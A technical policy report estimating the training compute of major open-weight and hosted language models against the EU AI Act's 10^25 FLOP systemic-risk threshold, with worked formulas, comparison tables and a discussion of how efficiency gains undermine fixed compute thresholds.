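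Nvidia's next generation of models, Nemotron 4, may cross the threshold. *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (BNN Bloomberg, August 2026) is a Reuters story about the new family, based on reporting by The Information. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that the first member, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027. The family is unrelated to the similarly named Nemotron-4 340B, a 2024 model that is already above the threshold. If the planned trillion-parameter model activates a tenth of its parameters for each token, as Nemotron 3 Ultra does, it will cross 10^25 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which is less text than Nvidia used for Ultra.

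### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-1 took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

Grok-2 took about ten times as much training compute. xAI launched it as a hosted service on 13 August 2024 and released the weights later, which affects the deadline that applies to it. xAI has not disclosed the number of training tokens or the length of the run, so the 6 × P × D formula cannot be used. Epoch AI instead estimates 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP from two statements by xAI, recorded in *Compute-intensive models*, that Grok-2 used more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much as Grok-2.

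The comparison with GPT-4 is the weaker of the two clues. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. A model could have used more compute than GPT-4 and still be below the threshold if GPT-4's true figure is near the bottom of that range.

The comparison with Grok 3 is more useful, because Epoch AI could estimate that model's compute from its training time and cluster size. Epoch AI first estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 100,000 H100s. Its later table lists 3.5 × 10^26 and 80,000 chips. Dividing by 15 gives about 3.1 × 10^25 for Grok-2 on the older estimate and 2.3 × 10^25 on the newer one. The company's figure of "around 15 times" is rounded, but even if Grok 3 used 20 times as much compute as Grok-2, the lower estimate would put Grok-2 at 1.8 × 10^25, still above the threshold. At a ratio of 15, Grok-2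 would fall below the threshold only if Grok 3 used less than 1.5 × 10^26, under half of Epoch AI's lower estimate.

Epoch AI labels its Grok-2 estimate high-precision, as it does its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. That seems generous for a figure that depends on two comparative remarks. An estimate can also get this label despite doubtful inputs. The one for ByteDance's closed model Doubao-pro is "high-precision" in the mid-2025 list but is described as speculative in the database entry. Grok-2 is very probably above 10^25 FLOP, but how far above is uncertain.

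xAI offered Grok 3, from February 2025, and Grok 4, from July 2025, as services. The later table from Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold, with a cluster of 200,000 chips. No plausible error would bring either model below 10^25. They are far above every open-weight model in this section, so a release of either set of weights would leave little to argue about on compute. *Models Table* lists versions up to Grok 4.3, from 2026, but its parameter counts for them have no stated source and cannot support an estimate.

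### Mistral

The French company Mistral AI is the hardest of the four to assess because it has disclosed the least about its large models. It launched the first Mistral Large as a service on 26 February 2024, without publishing the weights. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the model's training compute depends on converting the training cost into GPU hours at Scaleway's prices.

Each step of that conversion can introduce an error. If Mistral paid less than Scaleway's listed price, it got more GPU hours for its money and the true compute is higher. If the reported cost included failed runs or anything other than computing, the true figure is lower. The result also depends on the assumed utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 7.7 million hours on an H100. At 35%, the same number of hours would give 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Epoch AI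 labels the estimate "low-precision", and it is too uncertain to show whether Mistral Large is above the threshold.

Mistral released Mistral Large 2 on 24 July 2024, one day after Llama 3.1 405B came out. Its weights are public, but the research licence covers only non-commercial use, and companies must buy a separate licence to run the model themselves commercially. It is a dense model with 123 billion parameters, and Mistral has not disclosed how many tokens it was trained on.

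Epoch AI filled that gap with an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its estimate for the first Mistral Large, evidence about the cluster Mistral may have used, a likely increase in scale between the two models, and the new model's score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Any error in the first model's estimate carries over into the second, and the benchmark evidence has the weaknesses already described, so Epoch AI marks this figure as low-precision too.

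The parameter count allows a rough check. For a dense model with 123 billion parameters, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 29 trillion training tokens, nearly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. That would have been a lot for mid-2024. If Mistral used the same 15.6 trillion tokens as Meta, the total would be much closer to the line:

C ≈ 6 × 1.23 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

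Mistral Large 2 would cross the 10^25 threshold if it was trained on about 13.6 trillion tokens. It is more likely above the threshold than below, but Epoch AI's central estimate may well be too high, and a dataset modestly smaller than Meta's would put the model below it. Of the four open-weight models that appear to exceed the threshold, this is the only one whose status could plausibly change if its developer published the size of the training dataset.

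The earlier open-weight Mixtral models are safely below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023, used 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, has 39 billion active parameters and would have needed about 43 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra report describes it as publicly available and gives its size as 675 billion parameters. Epoch AI's tables end before its release. The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model is a poor guide to its training compute, but the active parameter counts of other large models in Nvidia's comparisons suggest a rough range. The Chinese models GLM-5.1 and Qwen-3.5 have 40 billion active parameters out of 754 billion and 17 billion out of 397 billion, and Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion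 active. If Mistral Large 3 has between 17 billion and 55 billion active parameters, it would cross the threshold somewhere between 30 trillion and 98 trillion training tokens.

Few developers have reported using that much text, though Meta reported 40 trillion tokens for Scout. Mistral Large 3 is therefore probably below the threshold, counting only pre-training compute. This conclusion is low-confidence because the range for the active parameters is assumed and there is no information about the tokens, the hardware or the reinforcement learning.

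Mistral Medium 3.5, from 2026, could be more likely than Mistral Large 3 to exceed the threshold, despite being smaller. *Models Table* lists it at 128 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Mistral Large 3, but again gives no source. If that figure is correct and the model is dense, training it on 13 trillion tokens would reach 10^25 FLOP, and many developers now train on more tokens than that.

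### Estimates for each model

The table lists models with public weights first, then those that the developer offered only as a service or never released. The confidence column applies to whether a model is above or below the threshold, not to the exact figure. Llama 4 Scout, for example, is so far below the threshold that a twofold error would not change its status.

| Model | Date | Weights public? | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence | Above 10^25? |
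|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Yes, some uses restricted | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | Above |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 14 June 2024 | Yes | 1.8 × 10^25 | High | Above |
| Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | Yes, released later | 3.0 × 10^25 | Fairly high | Above |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | Yes, non-commercial licence | 2.1 × 10^25, possibly nearer 1.2 × 10^25 | Low | Probably above |
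| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | Yes | 6.3–7.9 × 10^24 | Medium | Probably below |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 December 2024 | Yes | 6.9 × 10^24 | Medium | Probably below |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | Yes | 6.6 × 10^24, pre-training only | Medium | Probably below |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes | None; tokens unknown | Low | Probably below |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 April 2025 | Yes | 4.1 × 10^24 | High | Below |
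| Grok-1 | 4 November 2023 | Yes, since March 2024 | 2.9 × 10^24 | High | Below |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | Yes | 2.2 × 10^24 | High | Below |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | Yes | 7.7 × 10^23 | High | Below |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Service at launch | 5.0 × 10^26 | High | Above |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | Service at launch | 3.5–4.6 × 10^26 | High | Above |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Preview, 5 April 2025 | No release recorded | 5.2 × 10^25, preliminary | High, if completed as planned | Above |
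| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | No | 1.1 × 10^25 | Very low | Too close to tell |

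## How can a near-frontier model be trained with less than 10^25 FLOP?

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. It beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's tests with about a tenth of the training compute. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which scored close to OpenAI's best released model. Both were trained with well under 10^25 FLOP, mainly because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about one in eighteen of its parameters for each token.

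### How a mixture-of-experts model saves computation

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

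V3 has 61 layers. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), all but the first three contain 256 routed experts and one shared expert, which processes every token. For one token in one layer, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router has a list of the same length for each routed expert.
2. The router multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.
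3. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and so does the shared expert.
4. The layer adds their outputs together, weighting each routed expert by its share of the eight scores.

The other 248 experts do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score during selection to stop the router from overusing a few experts. After each training step, it lowers the correction if the expert was overloaded and raises it if the expert was underused. With an even load, each routed expert trains on one token in 32, or about 460 billion of V3's 14.8 trillion.

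V3's published totals are 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion used per token. These figures imply that the routed experts hold about 654 billion parameters. Each token uses about 20 billion of those, plus 17 billion that every token uses. The chips still have to store all 671 billion, so the design reduces computation but not memory use.

### DeepSeek-V3's training compute

The right parameter count for the 6 × P × D formula is therefore the active one:

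C ≈ 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. V3 would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens to reach it. Using all 671 billion parameters gives a very different answer:

C ≈ 6 × 6.71 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This count is eighteen times too high and would wrongly place V3 far above the threshold. The European Commission's guidance does not call for it, because the guidance offers the short formula only for some dense models.

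Some sources give V3's size as 685 billion parameters. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that 14 billion of these belong to an extra module, which DeepSeek added to teach the model to predict two tokens ahead. DeepSeek used the module during training, so its compute counts. If all 14 billion parameters had been active for every token, the module would have added 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The real figure is probably much lower, because the module has only one layer.

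DeepSeek also reported its GPU hours, which allows a better check than was possible for Llama 3.1 405B. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. With 2,048 chips, that is 54 days. Dividing the estimate by the chips' peak output at 16-bit precision gives the implied utilisation:

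U = 3.3 × 10^24 / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 35%

This is well within the typical range of 20% to 60%. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' peak speed. Utilisation was only 17% of that peak, which is a little low but plausible because some of the work stayed at higher precision. To pass 10^25 FLOP in the same hours, the chips would have had to reach 53% of their 8-bit peak. The hours alone don't rule that out, but they are consistent with the much lower compute estimate based on parameters and tokens.

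### Could the omitted compute close the gap?

The short formula leaves out some of the computation used for attention. A follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), puts V3's training compute at about 250 billion operations per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, the maximum length in its pre-training. The formula gives 222 billion. The higher figure raises the pre-training total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU hour.

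DeepSeek then trained V3 on longer passages of up to 128,000 tokens. This stage covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% as many as pre-training, but used 4.5% as many GPU hours. Much of the difference is probably due to attention, which takes more compute per token as passages get longer.

R1 started from V3's pre-trained weights, so the compute used to train those weights counts towards R1's total. DeepSeek disclosed the GPU hours for the remaining training in an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental precursor, took 101,000 GPU hours. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The table converts these hours into FLOP, assuming the same FLOP per GPU hour as in pre-training.

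| Stage | Basis | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, including attention | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 GPU hours | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 GPU hours | 7 × 10^21 |
| R1-Zero, R1 and their training data | 147,000 GPU hours | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| **Total** | | **4.1 × 10^24** |

The total for R1 is on the high side, because it includes V3's fine-tuning and all the work on R1-Zero, some of which may count as research. The figure for reinforcement learning is also more likely to be too high than too low. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, and DeepSeek capped the answers at 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 after that, so the model generated at most about 210 billion tokens. At eight operations per active parameter for each token, that is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half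 the estimate from GPU hours.

Even if the chips had run at their full 8-bit peak throughout the work on R1, the total would be 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the upper estimate for the extra prediction module to the table's total gives 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Allowing a further 30% for error raises this to 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold of 10^25.

Synthetic data could not make up the difference either. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It found that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but those were publicly accessible, so the compute used to generate them does not count. To add the missing 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to generate about 80 trillion private tokens with a model of V3's size, whereas R1's main fine-tuning dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens.

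A common objection to DeepSeek's cost figures is that they leave out most of what the company spent. At $2 per GPU hour, training V3 cost $5.6 million, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 added $294,000. *DeepSeek Debates*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, objects that the $6 million covers only GPU time for pre-training, and puts DeepSeek's spending on hardware over the company's history well above $500 million. DeepSeek's own report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The objection is sound as a point about the cost of becoming a company that can build V3, but it matters much less for the AI Act, because trial runs that only teach the staff something do not count towards training compute.

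### How good were V3 and R1 when they came out?

DeepSeek compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama did better on a few tests, including reading comprehension, but V3 scored 64.4 to Llama's 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and 61.6 to 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems. V3's advantage therefore did not depend on the reasoning examples that DeepSeek later took from an internal R1 model for fine-tuning.

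The next table gives percentage scores for the finished models. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, and SimpleQA tests factual recall. GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimated the compute figures for GPT-4o and Claude.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
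|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | No estimate |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 84.0 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.1 | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 24.5 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA | 17.1 | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

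V3 beat Llama on every test in the table. It was much better at mathematics than either closed model, but behind Claude on science and software and behind both on factual recall. R1 was about level with o1 on mathematics and software but clearly behind it on factual recall.

DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, provides outside evidence. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the site's ranking that adjusts for answer style. Leading models have since far surpassed all of these scores, but R1 was at or very near the frontier at the time.

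The compute comparison is most reliable for Llama, because Meta disclosed the inputs. Epoch AI inferred the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores, so those figures are weak evidence that the two models used ten times as much compute as V3. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above the threshold includes no DeepSeek models.

### How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

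V3 is an example of a general trend in which better architectures, data and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Estimates of how quickly the required compute falls vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a rate of about threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives a newer and higher central estimate, that the compute required for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. To separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, it compares models within each of three generations of Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. These comparisons show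 how much capability extra compute adds, and the paper attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods.

The range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama comparison. The first two generations imply a rate of four- or fivefold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, a result that Ho and colleagues trust less. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

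Training efficiency may not improve at the same rate for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They removed modern components from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. By their extrapolation, most of the remaining progress came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. These were the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. A developer training a model with 10^21 FLOP may therefore have gained much less than one training near the legal threshold.

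At these rates, a fixed compute threshold can quickly become a poor measure of capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B could be trained with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. If it falls sixfold, this would take about nine months. V3 took five months and used far less than 10^25 FLOP. That pace would reduce the compute needed more than 200-fold in a year, which is outside all the published ranges. It is more likely that Llama 3.1 405B used an unusually large amount of compute for its capability, so comparing these two models gives poor evidence of the general trend.

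The mixture-of-experts design probably does not explain the whole difference. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with about a twofold gain, a figure they took from earlier research. V3 uses only one-eighteenth of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but that does not make it as capable as a dense model of the same size. Better data and training methods must have contributed too.

### What this means for the threshold

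The Act presumes that Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B are systemic-risk models, but not V3 or R1, although V3 outperformed Llama on most of DeepSeek's comparisons. The developers' duties can therefore differ greatly. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. If that release meets the other conditions of the open-source exemption, DeepSeek has only the copyright and training-summary duties for R1, while Meta has the full set of duties for Llama 3.1 405B, an older and weaker model.

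Training compute is also a poor guide to a model's risks. DeepSeek acknowledges that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous material, such as instructions for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such instructions more workable. It also acknowledges that anyone can weaken a public model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it is only a first filter. It can be applied before there is a finished model to test, and its mistakes can be corrected because developers can contest a classification and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

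This is a good reason to start with compute, but misclassified models below the threshold are less likely to be corrected than those above it. A developer above the threshold has an incentive to contest its status, while one below it has little reason to draw attention to its model. Under the Guidelines, only compute thresholds currently trigger the duty to notify, so the Commission has to find strong models below them by other means. By the time it finds an open-weight model, thousands of people may have downloaded the files.

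How many models the 10^25 FLOP threshold misses also depends on whether capability is judged against other models or against a fixed level of danger. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 points a year on their scale, while better methods would add about 0.3 points a year at constant compute. At those rates, models trained just below 10^25 FLOP will gradually fall behind the frontier, and fewer of them will match "the most advanced" models, as the Act's definition requires. But they will keep improving. If a capability is dangerous regardless of what the best models can do, developers will eventually be able to reach it below any fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* argues that a threshold must come down once that happens, and that limits on compute would probably stop working if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

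## Have the newest Chinese and American open-weight models crossed the threshold?

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, have probably crossed the threshold. Moonshot, a Beijing company, published the weights of K3 in July 2026 and of K3.1 Pro in November. Both models use 104 billion parameters for each token, so they would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly the number that Moonshot used for a much smaller model a year earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Amazon's Ergo are too close to the threshold to classify. The leading open-weight models from Alibaba, Z.ai and OpenAI are below it or probably below it.

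With an active parameter count but no token count, the 6 × P × D formula still gives the number of tokens at which a model crosses:

D = 10^25 / (6 × P)

The next step is to compare that number with the amount of training data developers use, such as 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 20 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra and about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. A model that would cross the threshold at 16 trillion tokens has therefore probably crossed it, while one that would need 100 trillion almost certainly has not. The legal total is at least as large as the pre-training figure.

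### Moonshot's Kimi models

The first trillion-parameter Kimi model was far below the threshold. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, gives 32 billion active parameters, 1 trillion in total and 15.5 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot released K2.5, which also handles images, in January 2026. According to AgentWiki, an online reference on AI agents, K2.5 trained on 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Moonshot mixed in the images early instead of adding them to a nearly finished text model, so this was a large, separate training run. If K2.5 started from K2's weights, K2's compute counts as well, and the two runs total about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Later versions of K2 would have needed about 22 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold.

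K3 is much more expensive to train per token. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report that accompanied the weights, gives 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active, more than three times as many active parameters as K2:

D = 10^25 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13, or 16 trillion tokens

The table shows how much compute K3's pre-training would have taken at several token counts. Anyone who knows the actual token count can replace the range with a single figure.

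| Training tokens | Same count as | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | – | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 15.5 trillion | Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| 20 trillion | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 30.5 trillion | Kimi K2 and K2.5 together | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 40 trillion | Llama 4 Scout | 2.5 × 10^25 |

To stay below 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on at most 3% more tokens than it used for K2. That would have been an unusually small dataset for a model of this kind. K3 crosses the threshold at 154 training tokens per active parameter, while K2 had about 480, DeepSeek-V3 had 400 and Nemotron 3 Ultra had about 360.

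Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, supports the same conclusion. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that recent models were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 "Chinchilla" study recommended. That recommendation is usually given as 20 tokens per parameter, which would put recent models at about 400. At 400 tokens per active parameter, K3 would have trained on about 42 trillion tokens and used 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

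A lower number is plausible because good text is limited, and a developer that triples the size of its model doesn't have to triple its data. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on only 39 tokens per parameter. Moonshot also reports that K3's design and training recipe are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so K3 could have improved on K2 without using more text.

But Moonshot seems to have wanted to spend more on pre-training. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, summarises the report's argument that open-weight developers had moved quickly on reinforcement learning but neglected larger models and more data. A company with this view would be unlikely to cut its dataset.

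Even if K3 was pretrained on no more tokens than K2, it would have been only 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP short of the threshold, and post-training could easily have closed that gap. At eight operations per active parameter per token, it would take about 390 billion tokens of reinforcement learning. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which the model practises computer tasks, during training and evaluation. An average of about 7,700 tokens per sandbox would be enough, which is less than a quarter of what DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero in a single answer.

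Some of this work may not count towards the threshold. Besides the evaluations, the work included reinforcement learning for nine specialised teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot then trained a single model to imitate them. As with Nemotron 3 Ultra, it is unclear whether the Commission would count the teachers' training.

The compute used by attention is a smaller source of uncertainty. For DeepSeek-V3, a fuller calculation gave about an eighth more compute than the short formula. The same correction would lower K3's crossing point to about 14 trillion tokens, but the true correction may be smaller because three-quarters of K3's layers use a form of attention that needs less compute.

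The evidence for K3.1 Pro is slightly stronger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". Its total training compute therefore includes K3's. K3.1 Pro must be above the threshold if K3 is, and it probably is even if K3 ended just below.

Neither model is clearly above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For K3, the answer depends on the size of its training dataset. If it was trained on around 12 trillion tokens, it would be below the threshold even if the compute estimate were 30% too low. If it was trained on about 23 trillion tokens or more, it would be above the threshold even if the estimate were 30% too high.

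Accounts of K3's licence differ. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports a modified MIT licence, while Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, notes on the release, describes the licence for the weights as more restrictive than MIT. The licence doesn't affect the compute count and would matter only if K3 turned out to be below the threshold, because Moonshot might then want to rely on the open-source exemptions.

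### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which appeared in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. That is more than half as many as K3, but *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives its active count as only 49 billion, less than half of K3's:

D = 10^25 / (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13, or 34 trillion tokens

DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training would cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens, 2.3 times the number DeepSeek used for V3. If DeepSeek used 20 trillion, pre-training took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. If it used 40 trillion, as Meta did for Llama 4 Scout, pre-training took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both token counts are plausible for a 2026 flagship model, so V4-Pro belongs in the uncertain group.

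Reinforcement learning could put V4-Pro over the threshold if the pre-training token count were slightly above 30 trillion. At 32 trillion tokens, for instance, pre-training would fall about 6 × 10^23 FLOP short, and training on 1.5 trillion tokens of the model's own output would close that gap. DeepSeek used far less reinforcement learning for R1, but that was more than a year before V4-Pro, and developers have since put far more compute into post-training.

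The models that DeepSeek released between R1 and V4 are almost certainly below the threshold. *Models Table* lists V3.1 and V3.2 at 685 billion parameters, the same size it gives for V3. If they reuse V3's weights and design, they started with about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP and would have needed roughly 27 trillion more tokens to cross the threshold, nearly twice as many as V3's entire pre-training used.

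### Alibaba's Qwen models

Of Alibaba's older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B came closest to the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training this dense model took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 18 trillion training tokens. It would have crossed the threshold at 23 trillion. If the true compute were 30% higher than the estimate, it would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

Generating private synthetic data is unlikely to have pushed Qwen2.5-72B over the threshold. Alibaba would have had to generate about 15 trillion tokens with a model of the same size to add the remaining 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen2.5-72B is probably below the threshold, but not by a wide margin.

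Alibaba's later open-weight models are larger, but most need less computation per token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. It would cross the threshold only after training on about 76 trillion tokens. The Guidelines give an example of a model with 600 million parameters, the same size as the smallest Qwen3 model, trained on 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used that many tokens for Qwen3-235B-A22B, training it took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

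Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B has more active parameters and would cross the threshold at 48 trillion training tokens. Pre-training it on 40 trillion would have taken 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, released in February 2026, among other open-weight designs. This model would cross at 98 trillion tokens, the highest count of the three, although it has 162 billion more total parameters than the first.

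Alibaba sells access to its Max models but keeps their weights private. *Models Table* lists Qwen3-Max at 1 trillion parameters and Qwen3.7-Max at 2 trillion, but gives no source for either figure. Both models may well be above the threshold, but they don't belong on a list of open-weight models, and their sizes can't be used to judge the Qwen models that people can download.

Qwen 3.8 is harder to classify because Alibaba has previewed it but not released its weights. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, mentions the July 2026 preview of this 2.4-trillion-parameter model in a passage about upcoming open releases. If the model activates the same share of its parameters as Qwen3.5, it would have about 103 billion active parameters and, like K3, would cross the threshold if trained on 16 trillion tokens.

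### Z.ai, MiniMax and Huawei

GLM-5.1, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), is probably below the threshold. A comparison in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra report lists it with 40 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold at about 42 trillion training tokens. Pre-training would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP with 20 trillion tokens, or 9.6 × 10^24 with 40 trillion, the number used for Scout.

Z.ai has updated the series quickly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture given at Harvard, lists the open-weight releases of GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. If each version is trained further from the previous version's weights, the compute adds up, and a series that began well below the threshold can approach it without any single large training run. GLM-5.3's status is therefore somewhat less certain than GLM-5.1's, even if the two models are the same size.

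Two older Zhipu models appear on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above the threshold. Epoch estimates GLM-4's training compute at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its size and training data, and GLM-4-Plus's at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. The list records no release of weights for either, so this report does not count them as open-weight models.

MiniMax's M2.5 is one of the clearest examples of a capable model that is probably below the threshold. According to Brain Drip, an educational website, it has 230 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. A model with that many active parameters would have to train on 167 trillion tokens to reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. In February 2026, M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

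*Models Table* lists the company's newer M3 at one trillion parameters. With 20 trillion training tokens, it would cross the threshold only if at least 83 billion of those parameters, or one in twelve, were active. If it activates one in 23, as M2.5 does, it would need about 38 trillion tokens to cross. M3 is probably below the threshold, but its active parameter count is an assumption.

Huawei's Pangu Ultra may not belong on the list, even though its estimated training compute is above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's parameters and data, which is 10% above the threshold. *Models Table* lists 135 billion parameters, and for a dense model of that size the estimate implies about 13.6 trillion training tokens. The estimate is labelled high-precision, but an error well within the Commission's margin would put the model below the threshold.

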